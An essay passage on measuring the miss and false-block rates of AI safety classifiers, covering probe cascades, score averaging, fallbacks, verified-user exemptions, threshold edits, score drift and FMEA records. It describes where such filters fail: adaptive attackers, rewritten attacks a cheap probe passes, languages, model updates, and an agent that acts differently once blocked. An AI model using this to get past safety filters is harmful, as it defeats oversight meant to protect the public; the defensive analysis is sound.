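But the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of the methods. They also drew the curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes its best point look slightly better than it would on new data.

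The savings are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The probe costs almost nothing, so deferring 8% of cases to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues report another cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which must defer fewer cases.

Deferring more cases to the larger model beyond the best setting raised the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more expensive than Flash, gave worse results at every level of cost.

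The cascade could also miss many rewritten attacks, even though Flash is better at recognising them. If the probe gives such an attack a very low score, the request goes through without Flash examining it. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### Averaging two scores

A system can also average the scores of two classifiers and apply one threshold to the average. If the classifiers' errors are unrelated, a harmless request that gets a high score from one will usually get an ordinary score from the other, so the average stays low.

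For two equally good versions of the example classifier, the distance between the harmless and harmful curves grows from 3 to

3 × √(2 / (1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between their scores among requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, the miss rates are:

| Correlation between the two classifiers | Miss rate of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 12% |
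| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 47% |
| 1 (identical scores) | 54% |

If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, averaging their scores misses fewer harmful requests than the two-stage cascade in the earlier example, which missed 24%. The cascade lets a harmful request through if either stage narrowly fails to flag it, however high the other classifier would score it. Averaging uses both scores, but normally requires running both classifiers on every request.

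Combining two classifiers loses most of its benefit when their scores are highly correlated, so adding a classifier of a different type can help more than adding another of the same type. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get round Anthropic's filters, with every classifier or combination set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Combining two language-model classifiers gave a modest improvement. Combining one of them with a probe let the fewest attacks succeed, and that pair's scores were less strongly correlated than those of the two language-model classifiers.

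The final Anthropic system uses both ideas. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system adds the probe's score, weighted 0.55, to the second classifier's score, weighted 0.45, and uses the total to decide whether to block. This gives most of the benefit of averaging while running the second classifier, which takes more compute, on only 5.5% of traffic.

The test had two weaknesses. The team chose the weights for each pair using the same data it used to score the pair, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. The test also used old attacks, none of which were designed to defeat the combination.

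The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A team that adds a probe should therefore check the false-block rate for scientists separately.

### Clearer rules and harmless look-alikes

Better rules and training can help a single classifier catch more harm without blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained its classifier, which cut fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%, though part of that drop came from deciding to allow more.

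Training a classifier on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, called hard negatives, teaches it to tell the two apart. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short hard negatives that security experts had selected and labelled, such as questions about how a well-known data breach happened. They also created conversations that resemble a gradually escalating attack but never become malicious.

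The resulting probe blocked 6.7% of the short hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only written instructions, blocked 14.1%, and the smaller Flash Lite blocked 25.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also blocked 6.7%, but it missed 16.0% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for the probe. The look-alikes probably helped, but the probe and the language models differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

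A comparison on long prompts gives better evidence that training material matters. One type of probe missed 87.9% of attacks with very long attached text when trained only on short prompts, but 1.3% when also trained on long ones. The share of ordinary long prompts it wrongly blocked rose from 0.0% to 1.2%, and training cost 22 times as much. Because of its different design, the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments missed only 3.0% of these attacks without training on long prompts.

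Some classifiers score an answer as the model writes it. Their training labels apply to the whole exchange, but they have to score each token before the rest is written. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and simple training would teach the classifier to give that paragraph a higher harm score.

Cunningham and colleagues weighted the training toward the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it isn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word is less likely to stop a harmless answer. With both changes, the probe let through fewer attacks than with either alone, at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

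A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might type the same question about a virus. A classifier that reads only the text must give both requests the same score, however well it is trained. The deployer then has to either choose a response that is tolerable in both cases or find out more about who is asking.

### Falling back instead of refusing

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes a false block less damaging. Under the cost rule, this justifies a lower threshold.

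Suppose the example team considers one miss as bad as 85 refusals of harmless requests, which puts its threshold at 3.09. If a fallback is only a tenth as bad as a refusal, one miss is as bad as 850 fallbacks, and the threshold should drop to about 2.32. The lower threshold raises the false-block rate from 0.1% to about 1% and reduces the miss rate from 54% to 25%.

This is a move along the same curve. The service diverts about 100,000 harmless requests a day instead of refusing 10,000. The filter catches nearly 290 more harmful requests a day, and the team estimates that the total burden on users stays the same.

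The factor of ten is an assumption. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, giving general information instead of a flat refusal reduced negative reactions by more than half. If a fallback is half as bad as a refusal, the best threshold is 2.86, where the false-block rate is 0.2% and the miss rate is still 44%.

How much a fallback helps also depends on the product. A person in a chat window may barely notice one, but a developer whose software isn't set up for fallbacks still gets an error. For that developer, a block is as disruptive as it would be without a fallback, so a threshold chosen for the chat window would be too strict.

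With fallback, the weaker model also answers harmful requests. At the 1% setting, the filter diverts 75% of them from the stronger model. If the weaker model gave 38% as much dangerous help, fallback would prevent about 46% of the harm, the same as outright refusal at the 0.1% setting. If it gave more than that, the service would do better to use the 0.1% setting and refuse the smaller number of flagged requests outright.

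Opus 5, the fallback model for biology requests, is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and cannot help a malicious user as much, according to Anthropic. A risk analysis needs an estimate of how much less it can help, and a new estimate whenever the company switches to a newer fallback model.

### Looser filters for verified users

A filter that uses information about the user can treat identical requests differently. If a company has checked that someone works in a vaccine laboratory, that person's question about viruses is less likely to be harmful. Wrongly blocking it also does more harm, because the person needs the answer for work. Under the cost rule, both are reasons to set a higher threshold for that person.

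Verification can also help the service catch more harm from other users. In the earlier example of a service with a 0.1% budget, chemists sent 1% of harmless requests but received half of the false blocks. If they all moved to a separate filter that rarely blocked them, the service could raise the false-block rate for other users from 0.05% to 0.1% and stay within its budget. On the example curves, that lowers the miss rate from 61% to 54%.

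This gain depends on few attackers getting verified. Even with no filter on verified accounts, the service would let through less harm than before as long as fewer than about one in six harmful requests came from those accounts. That assumes each missed request does the same damage, which is doubtful because verified users may also get more capable models.

Anthropic has a programme for each of its two most heavily filtered subjects, biology and cybersecurity. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic says its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic also offers a newer model to vetted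 organisations through the same programmes, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that it blocks ransomware development even for verified users. Approval covers dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence. The programme therefore seems to change which subjects the filter blocks, not just the score at which it blocks them. Approved users can still get false positives, and Anthropic invites them in the email to submit the details for review.

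It is less clear how Anthropic decides who qualifies. In an earlier document, Anthropic described manually vetting users for exemption from its classifiers. It considered whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an undated application form, excludes organisations with a "zero data retention" arrangement, probably because Anthropic wants records it can check for misuse after loosening a filter.

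OpenAI has similar schemes. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and its Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. For security work, it runs Trusted Access for Cyber. A user who enrolled in it described it on bubbles.town as similar to Anthropic's programme.

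Schemes that depend on institutions exclude some legitimate users. Independent researchers and students often can't show that they have suitable controls the way a university with a biosafety office can. The student teams whose requests Campbell and colleagues studied were defending real systems but might have struggled to qualify. Users who don't qualify still face the public filter, which may become stricter once the company assumes professionals have another way to get access.

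Real scientists can also ask for dangerous help. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, described one blocked request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity.

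Neither report says that these scientists were verified users, but someone applying for a research grant could plausibly pass a check of their employer and qualifications. Such a check also cannot show whether an account has been stolen or what a user will do with the answer. A company that loosens the filter for verified users therefore has to rely more on monitoring what they do.

An exemption can also cover far more traffic than a risk analysis assumes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described an 11-month gap in filtering. The chats were with contractors, not customers in a verification programme, but a miss rate measured on filtered traffic does not account for them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

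## Why a miss rate means something only at a recorded threshold

A classifier's miss rate depends on the threshold. The example classifier misses 25% of harmful requests at one threshold and 61% at another. Even a classifier that scores requests at random misses nothing if the threshold is low enough to block everything. A risk analysis that records only "25% missed" therefore leaves out the threshold needed to interpret that figure.

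Readers can't work out a filter's miss rate from the area under its ROC curve. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had 23 AI models score how likely instructions to AI agents were to break safety rules. Three of the models had nearly the same area, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at the low false-block rates where a filter would have to run.

Analysts should at least record the threshold next to the miss rate, because results can vary widely with the threshold, as they did for two of the filters that Tasawong and colleagues tested. But a threshold is only a point on one classifier's scale, and the same value can give very different error rates if the traffic, the kind of harm, the software version or the definition of a miss changes.

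### The same threshold on other harmless traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three of their filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the filters refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of requests. The third filter had two stages, and its threshold was set with the second stage running alone, so the full system would refuse less than 0.1% even on WildChat. For the other two, the most likely explanation is that a smaller share of live requests than of WildChat conversations resembled the harmful material.

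A lower refusal rate is better for users, but it can mean that the filter misses harmful requests the team could have blocked while keeping refusals at an acceptable rate. Suppose harmless live requests in the example service score slightly lower than the test requests, so the threshold of 3.09 blocks 0.036% of them instead of 0.1%. The team could lower the threshold to 2.80 before the live rate reached 0.1%. If the scores of harmful requests stayed the same, the miss rate would fall from 54% to 42%.

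A detector can also flag far more harmless prompts than planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreak attempts in a model's internal numbers. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on which of four models it guarded. They used only 200 Dolly prompts to set the thresholds, so chance could have put the true rate a few percentage points away from 5%, but not this far.

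When MTK guarded Llama-2, it caught an average of 96.5% of the prompts across twelve families of attack at the Dolly threshold. The false-block rate at that threshold was 23.6% on the real users' prompts, so summarizing the result as "3.5% missed at a 5% false-block rate" would understate the false blocks on those prompts.

A threshold that produces no false alarms during calibration can still produce many on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes an AI agent guardrail that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models after its threshold was raised. The higher threshold also reduced true positives for one model from 11 of 19 to 1. On new harmless tasks, it still flagged 15 of 192 replies from that model and 69 of 192 from the other.

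A team can correct a false-block rate by scoring harmless examples from the new traffic and moving the threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) covers filters for images with text. In that paper, a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless items on one benchmark flagged up to 79.5% of the harmless items on another. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to about 5%. But the classifier no longer scored hazardous items higher than harmless ones on the new benchmark, and moving the threshold can't fix that, so a filter can have the intended false-block rate and still miss most of the harm.

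### Two refusal rates for the "last-generation" filter

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, the "last-generation" system in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues refused only 0.073% of traffic. The name suggests the same filter, but Cunningham and colleagues had built their own version of the older design, and almost everything else differed too:

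| | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 0.38 points | 0.073% |
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | Queries that the system refused |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | First week of live traffic |
| Harm covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Answer classifier | Based on Claude 3.5 Haiku | A smaller internal model |
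| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Limit used to set thresholds | 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations, plus two looser limits | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |

The broader rules can't explain the lower rate, because broader rules should raise it. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Chance alone can't explain the lower rate either, since the 0.38 points could plausibly have been as low as 0.2, but not as low as 0.07.

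The stricter limit on WildChat refusals is one likely cause. Another is the change of unit from conversations to queries, since a conversation can contain several queries and the classifiers can stop any of them. If each conversation had five queries and refusals fell at random, refusing 0.073% of queries would affect about 0.36% of conversations, which is nearly the older figure. Either cause could explain most of the gap, and the two papers don't contain the measurements needed to tell how much each contributed.

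How much the newer system seems to improve on the older one depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% with the 0.38 points, which makes refusals look nearly 90% lower. Against the 0.073% that they measured themselves, the reduction is about a third. The second comparison is better but still imperfect, because the newer system guarded a later model and its rate comes from a month of running in the background, although a figure caption in the same paper attributes all the refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

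A miss rate also applies only to the system it was measured on. A risk analysis would be wrong to credit "Constitutional Classifiers" with the prototype's 3,000 hours of human testing, the chemical-weapons filter's results on synthetic jailbreaks and a refusal rate of 0.05%, because those results don't all come from one filter.

### Other kinds of harm, other rules and other languages

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and so has a single operating point on any given material. It caught 85% of the violations in a set of 60 proposed agent actions and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, it caught 54% of the malicious instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary ones.

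The miss rate rose from 15% to 46%, although the software and its setting stayed the same and the false-block rate barely changed. Ray attributes the difference to Llama Guard's categories, which were designed for harmful content and only partly cover an agent breaking its owner's rules. The samples are small. AgentDojo supplied 35 malicious instructions, so the true share caught could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but neither percentage is precise.

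Results can also vary within one kind of harm. When Sharma and colleagues had people test Anthropic's prototype, four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest of the ten forbidden questions, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Two teams could publish very different miss rates for the same filter if one tested five easy questions and the other tested five hard ones.

A miss rate also depends on the written rules for what counts as harmful. *FlexGuard* (2026) compared filters under stricter and looser definitions of harm. Existing filters did substantially worse when the definition changed, even after the researchers tuned the threshold for each definition or wrote the definition into the filter's instructions. A filter whose scores follow one definition may rank items badly under another.

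Language can matter as much as the kind of harm. Wang and Li also compared filters by F1 on prompts in many languages. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, and NemoGuard fell from 95.4 to 21.1, while PolyGuard fell only from 91.2 to 84.9. These scores show that a filter's English result doesn't reliably predict its Arabic one, but they don't separate missed harm from wrong blocks.

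F1 can also make misses look milder than they are. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested filters on 100 plainly harmful prompts in each of six languages. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. With no harmless prompts in the test, a filter can't block anything wrongly, and F1 depends only on recall *r*:

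F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

The published scores fit this formula exactly if the filter caught 98 of the English prompts and 61 of the Bengali ones, which would mean it missed 2% in English and 39% in Bengali. The larger version had the same English score but caught 91 of the Bengali prompts, so a record that names only "Llama Guard 3" could refer to a filter that misses 9% of the Bengali prompts or one that misses 39%.

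### The software behind the score

For an activation probe, the record also has to include the version of the guarded model, because updating the model can change the scores even if the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the guarded models. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates to public models.

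The false-block rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058, because the updates shifted the scores without much changing their order. A record of the probe's version, threshold and area under the curve would have looked correct even as the false-block rate changed.

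Some detectors, such as MTK, also depend on a stored set of examples. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 harmful and harmless reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped some of these without changing the method, and found that improving coverage of one family of attacks could worsen coverage of others. The reference prompts are therefore part of the detector's version, as training data is for an ordinary classifier.

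If a system combines several scores, the threshold applies to the combined score. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the probe 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45 in their final system, but used a plain average in some earlier experiments. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 4, the second classifier gives it 1, and the threshold is 2.6. With the weights, the combined score is 2.65 and the system blocks the exchange. With a plain average, the score would be 2.5 and the system would let the exchange through.

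The record also needs to include the threshold at which the first stage escalates an exchange. Two systems with the same final threshold of 2.6 can miss very different amounts of harm if one escalates 5% of traffic and the other 1%.

### What counts as a miss

Sharma and colleagues replayed prompts from the human tests of Anthropic's prototype. With only its usual safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

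With the classifiers in place, 0.5% of all prompts got a harmful answer. The model alone would have answered 14% harmfully, so the classifiers missed roughly 3.6% of the cases in which they were needed (0.5 / 14). A risk analysis usually needs the 3.6% figure as its miss rate. If the occurrence rating already reflects how often the model refuses by itself, using 0.5% would count those refusals twice.

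The miss rate also depends on how much detail an answer must contain to count as harmful. In the human tests, nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions when each answer needed at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the unrestricted model, no report got answers to more than five. Their automated tests of the later filter used a lower standard, which an answer could meet by covering a quarter of the expected topics.

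Some tests measure how many attack prompts a filter catches, not how many harmful answers it prevents. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels of two well-known benchmarks by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track usable harm. They therefore describe their detection rates as shares of attack prompts caught.

The result also depends on what the system does after a detection. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, and they acknowledge that this may make attacks look less successful than they were. A user may already have read the useful part before the flag. Anthropic's error that let extra tokens through after a flag would not have changed the classifier's measured miss rate.

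Blocking one of an AI agent's actions can lead it to take another. Ray ran an agent through 389 tasks with and without a strict filter, using material that contained attackers' instructions. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the filter, but in 5 it succeeded only with the filter, because a block led the agent to act differently. For a second, more lenient filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Scoring a fixed list of actions can't reveal this effect, so a team that relies on a filter for agents has to test it with the agent running.

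### One row of an FMEA

Suppose that a team's risk analysis accounts for the example classifier only in the detection column. On a scale the team wrote itself, a miss rate of up to 30% gets a detection rating of 6, and one of up to 60% gets an 8. Any row with a risk priority number above 250 requires further action.

| | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The model writes weapon instructions | The model writes weapon instructions |
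| Effect | A user receives them | A user receives them |
| Credited control | Content classifier | Content classifier |
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 54% |
| Detection | 6 | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 216 | 288 |
| Result | Passes | Needs action |

If the worksheet has no column for the threshold, the two versions differ only in the miss rate and the numbers calculated from it. A reviewer who sees a miss rate of 25% cannot tell that the filter's threshold is set to 3.09.

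The passing result also depends on how many false blocks the product team will accept. On the example curves, the miss rate stays at or below 30% only if the threshold is about 2.48 or lower. At those thresholds, the filter blocks at least 0.66% of harmless requests, or about 66,000 a day. Whoever approves the row should therefore also get the product team to agree to the false-block rate.

The scale is invented, and another team could reasonably put the steps elsewhere. But any scale with steps can give very different miss rates the same rating and similar ones different ratings. On this scale, miss rates of 31% and 59% both get an 8, while moving from 29% to 31% adds 72 points to the risk priority number. The measured rate belongs in the row next to the rating, so that a reviewer can tell how close it is to a step.

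### How many test items the figures need

A miss rate from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of harmful items. For a measured miss rate *m* and *n* independent items, the usual 95% margin is about

± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

If a filter misses 50 of 200 harmful items, its estimated miss rate is 25%, with a margin of 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 31%. In the FMEA row, 31% would raise the detection rating to 8 and the risk priority number to 288, so 200 items are not enough to show that the row passes. With the same measured rate, the team would need about 290 items to keep the top of the range at 30%. A margin of 3 points would take about 800 items, and a margin of 1 point about 7,200.

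Guaranteeing a low miss rate requires a minimum number of harmful examples. Ray used a method that picks a threshold from the lowest-scoring harmful examples and guarantees an average miss rate as long as future harm resembles those examples. Guaranteeing an average of at most 5% takes at least 19 examples. Ray split AgentDojo's 35 malicious instructions into halves, which left fewer than 19 in each, so for all 23 models the method could meet the guarantee only by blocking everything.

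False-block rates are hard to measure because they are so low. If the true rate were 0.05%, the chance of testing *n* harmless items without a block would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 6,000 items. If a filter blocks none of 6,000 harmless items, a team can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%. If the filter blocks one, the team needs about 9,500 items to support the same claim.

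A filter's true rate of wrongly blocking harmless requests has to be well below 0.05% for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. At a true rate of 0.01%, a filter would get through 6,000 harmless requests without a block only 55% of the time. Most deployers can easily collect that many harmless requests, but they need people who know the subject to check that every blocked one really was harmless.

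These calculations assume that the items are independent, and near-copies are not. Tehabsim and colleagues used one collection of 850 attack prompts that were all built around the same request. A filter that recognised that request could catch every prompt and still miss most other requests presented in the same way, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. A team should count distinct requests, not prompts, when it works out the margin.

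The margin also covers only chance variation in sampling from one kind of material. Testing 7,200 blunt requests in English would give a very precise miss rate for such requests, but no information about requests in Bengali or from people trying to get past the filter.

### The minimum record

Pan and colleagues argue that teams should tie reported failure rates to a versioned specification of how they measured them, instead of treating the rates as properties of the model. For a content filter, the specification can fit on one page. This is how it might look for the example classifier at its lowest threshold:

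| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and guarded model | Exact version of each, including any reference examples |
| Rules defining harm | Version and date of the written policy |
| Thresholds | 2.33, with no earlier stage |
| How the system combines scores | One score, not combined |
| Harmless test material | 10,000 live requests, with dates and languages |
| False-block rate | 1.0% (range 0.8% to 1.2%) |
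| Harmful test material | 300 distinct requests, with subjects, languages and whether the testers tried to evade the filter |
| Miss rate | 25% (range 20% to 30%) |
| Definition of a miss | The user receives at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give |
| Action on a flag | Stops the answer, with a test that no further text gets out |

An analyst should not trust a miss rate reported without all of these entries, because each one prevents a mistake that someone could make with the published figures above. Ray proposes a similar list for agents, which also covers whether the agent can tell that the filter has blocked it and how far an attacker could shift the scores.

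*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, reports the threshold with the results so that others can check the operating point. It uses one threshold for every dataset, chosen to keep false blocks at or below 1%. It also calculates the threshold each data source would have needed to reach that rate by itself. If those thresholds differ widely, a single one will be too strict for some users and too lenient for others. Other teams could easily add this calculation to their records.

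Engineers in the chemical industry apply a comparable test in layer of protection analysis, where they credit a safeguard with reducing a risk only if it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper on process safety, applies the test to alarms that require a person to respond.

A content filter is specific if the team has tested it on the harm named in the row. Llama Guard's 85% on one kind of violation doesn't count as evidence for its performance on another. The filter is dependable if its measured miss rate, including the margin, is low enough and the system reliably acts on a flag. It is auditable if someone outside the team can use the record to repeat the measurement and get the same result.

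Independence is the hardest of the four to show. The filter must not fail for the same reason as the safeguard before it, which is usually the model's own training to refuse. Anthropic built the classifiers in its 2025 prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, and a probe depends on the guarded model by design. Such a filter can still work well, but a prompt that gets past the model's training may be more likely than average to get past the filter too. The team should therefore measure the miss rate on requests that the model answers, as was done for the 3.6% calculated from Anthropic's replay.

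The alarm paper also recommends assuming that the operator will fail to respond at least half the time, unless the plant has shown that its alarm system performs adequately. In some cases, it recommends giving the alarm no credit at all. Under the same rule, a filter with no measured miss rate at its current threshold would be assumed to miss at least 50% of harmful requests. In the FMEA row, that gives a detection rating of at least 8 and a risk priority number of at least 288, so the row would fail until someone measured the miss rate at that threshold.

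## How later changes undo an approved risk analysis

Even a complete record of a filter's miss rate describes the filter only as it was when it was measured. Operators, policy teams and suppliers keep changing the filter, often without knowing that a risk analysis depends on it. The miss rate can also change while the filter stays the same, because users and attackers change what they send.

### One threshold, edited after approval

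Suppose a company has approved the FMEA row from the previous section. The threshold is 2.33, the filter misses 25% of harmful requests, and the row passes with a risk priority number of 216. Three months later, support staff are struggling with thousands of appeals a day, so the operations team decides to cut the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1%. An engineer edits one number in a configuration file, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09.

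| | At approval | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Appeals per day, if 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal | 5,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 750 | 464 |
| Harmful requests let through per day | 250 | 536 |
| Risk priority number in the approved row | 216 | 216 |
| Correct risk priority number | 216 | 288 |

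The filter's miss rate rises from 25% to 54%, so about 2.1 times as much harm gets through. Nothing in the approved row changes, so it still shows a pass when it should now show a fail.

Almost everything the operations team can easily measure improves. Complaints fall by 90% and precision rises about sixfold. The filter catches fewer harmful requests, 464 a day instead of 750, but a manager could easily mistake that for a drop in attacks.

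The change may still be the right decision. Each day, it avoids 90,000 false blocks and lets through 286 more harmful requests, which is about 315 false blocks avoided for each additional miss. A team that considers one miss as bad as 100 false blocks should make the change. But the people who approved the row accepted a filter that stops three quarters of the harm, and nobody asked them whether they would accept one that stops less than half.

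The team could also lower the false-block rate to 0.1% gradually, going from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.2% and then to 0.1%. Each step would let through roughly 85 to 115 more harmful requests a day, which might seem too small a change to report. But on the example curves, the row becomes wrong once the false-block rate falls below about 0.66%, which happens in the first step.

### Other changes with the same effect

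An edited threshold is fairly easy to trace, because somebody had to type the new number. Six other kinds of change can have the same effect. The examples below all start from the approved filter:

| Change | Example | Miss rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edited threshold | The team raises it to 3.09 | 54% |
| Retrained classifier, same threshold | Every score comes out 0.5 lower | 43% |
| Rewritten rules on what counts as harm | The new rules allow a fifth of the requests that used to count as harmful | 25% under the new rules, 40% under the old |
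| New vendor default | An upgrade leaves the filter off | 100% |
| Exemptions for some users | Exempt accounts send 10% of harmful requests | 33% |
| Shifted traffic | Attackers' new wording lowers the scores of harmful requests by 0.5 | 43% |
| Software fault | The system fails to score 10% of requests and lets them through | 33% |

Retraining a filter can make it miss more harmful requests while seeming only to improve it. If every score drops by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the filter blocks only 0.23% of harmless requests instead of 1%, which pleases users, but its miss rate rises to 43%. The ROC curve stays the same, so it can't be used to detect the change.

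When attackers reword their requests, the change is even harder to notice because the false-block rate stays at 1%. Changes in traffic can also undermine the analysis without affecting the miss rate. If the number of harmful requests doubles, the filter still misses 25% of them, but 500 a day get through instead of 250. The occurrence rating may then be wrong even though the detection rating is still correct.

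New rules change what the miss rate measures. After Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Fable 5 in August 2026, for example, a miss rate measured under the June rules no longer described the filter. In the table, both 25% and 40% are correct, and the company can truthfully report that its miss rate hasn't changed. The risk has increased only if the newly allowed requests were dangerous.

A vendor's default filter setting can change when a customer upgrades to a new model. For example, a risk analysis that assumes filtering by default would be wrong for recent Gemini models, so the customer has to check the default for each new model.

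Exempting users from the filter matters when attackers are among them. In the example, the approved row fails if exempt accounts send more than about 1 in 15 of the harmful requests. Anthropic left contractors' chats unfiltered for 11 months, which was an exemption of this kind, whatever the reason.

Software faults often arise outside the classifier. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers to its free content classifier, explains that the service can return an error instead of scores. An application that treats a missing score as a low one would let everything through during an outage. The guide also explains that when an application streams an answer, showing it to the user as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. A team that turns on streaming to make its chatbot feel faster could therefore leave the filter unable to stop answers before users see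 them, even though the classifier's measured miss rate would not change.

### Score drift in Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service

The best-documented case of scores changing under a fixed threshold is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to rate how toxic a comment is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment systems. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version.

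In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 text prompts that it had first scored before September 2020. With the same cut-off of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

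Rescoring would have affected a filter with a higher blocking threshold even more. The prompts came from 100,000 longer passages, selected so that 25,000 fell in each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, about 25,000 passages scored 0.5 or more, half the original number. Only 5,228 scored 0.75 or more, down from 25,000. A site that removed comments only at 0.75 or more would have removed about a fifth as many of these passages as before, without changing its own settings.

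The drop is hard to translate into a miss rate for two reasons. The makers of the collection picked passages by their old scores, so it contained many that the old model had overrated, and almost any new model would have scored those lower. Pozzobon and colleagues also had no independent labels to show which of the 10,000 prompts were toxic. Some of the drop was probably an improvement, since an early version of Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A deployer would have had to measure the filter again to find out whether it was now missing more harm or making fewer mistakes.

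Drift can also happen within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models on a public benchmark that was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and one of them moved from 35th place to 23rd. When they rescored a method for making models less toxic, published a few months earlier, one measure of toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change, and Jigsaw had told users that it couldn't notify them of every update.

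Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation left out. A site that allowed longer comments would therefore have missed more harm, however well the classifier did in tests on short ones.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat old measurements that used it, and any risk analysis that still relies on it will need a new classifier and a new miss rate.

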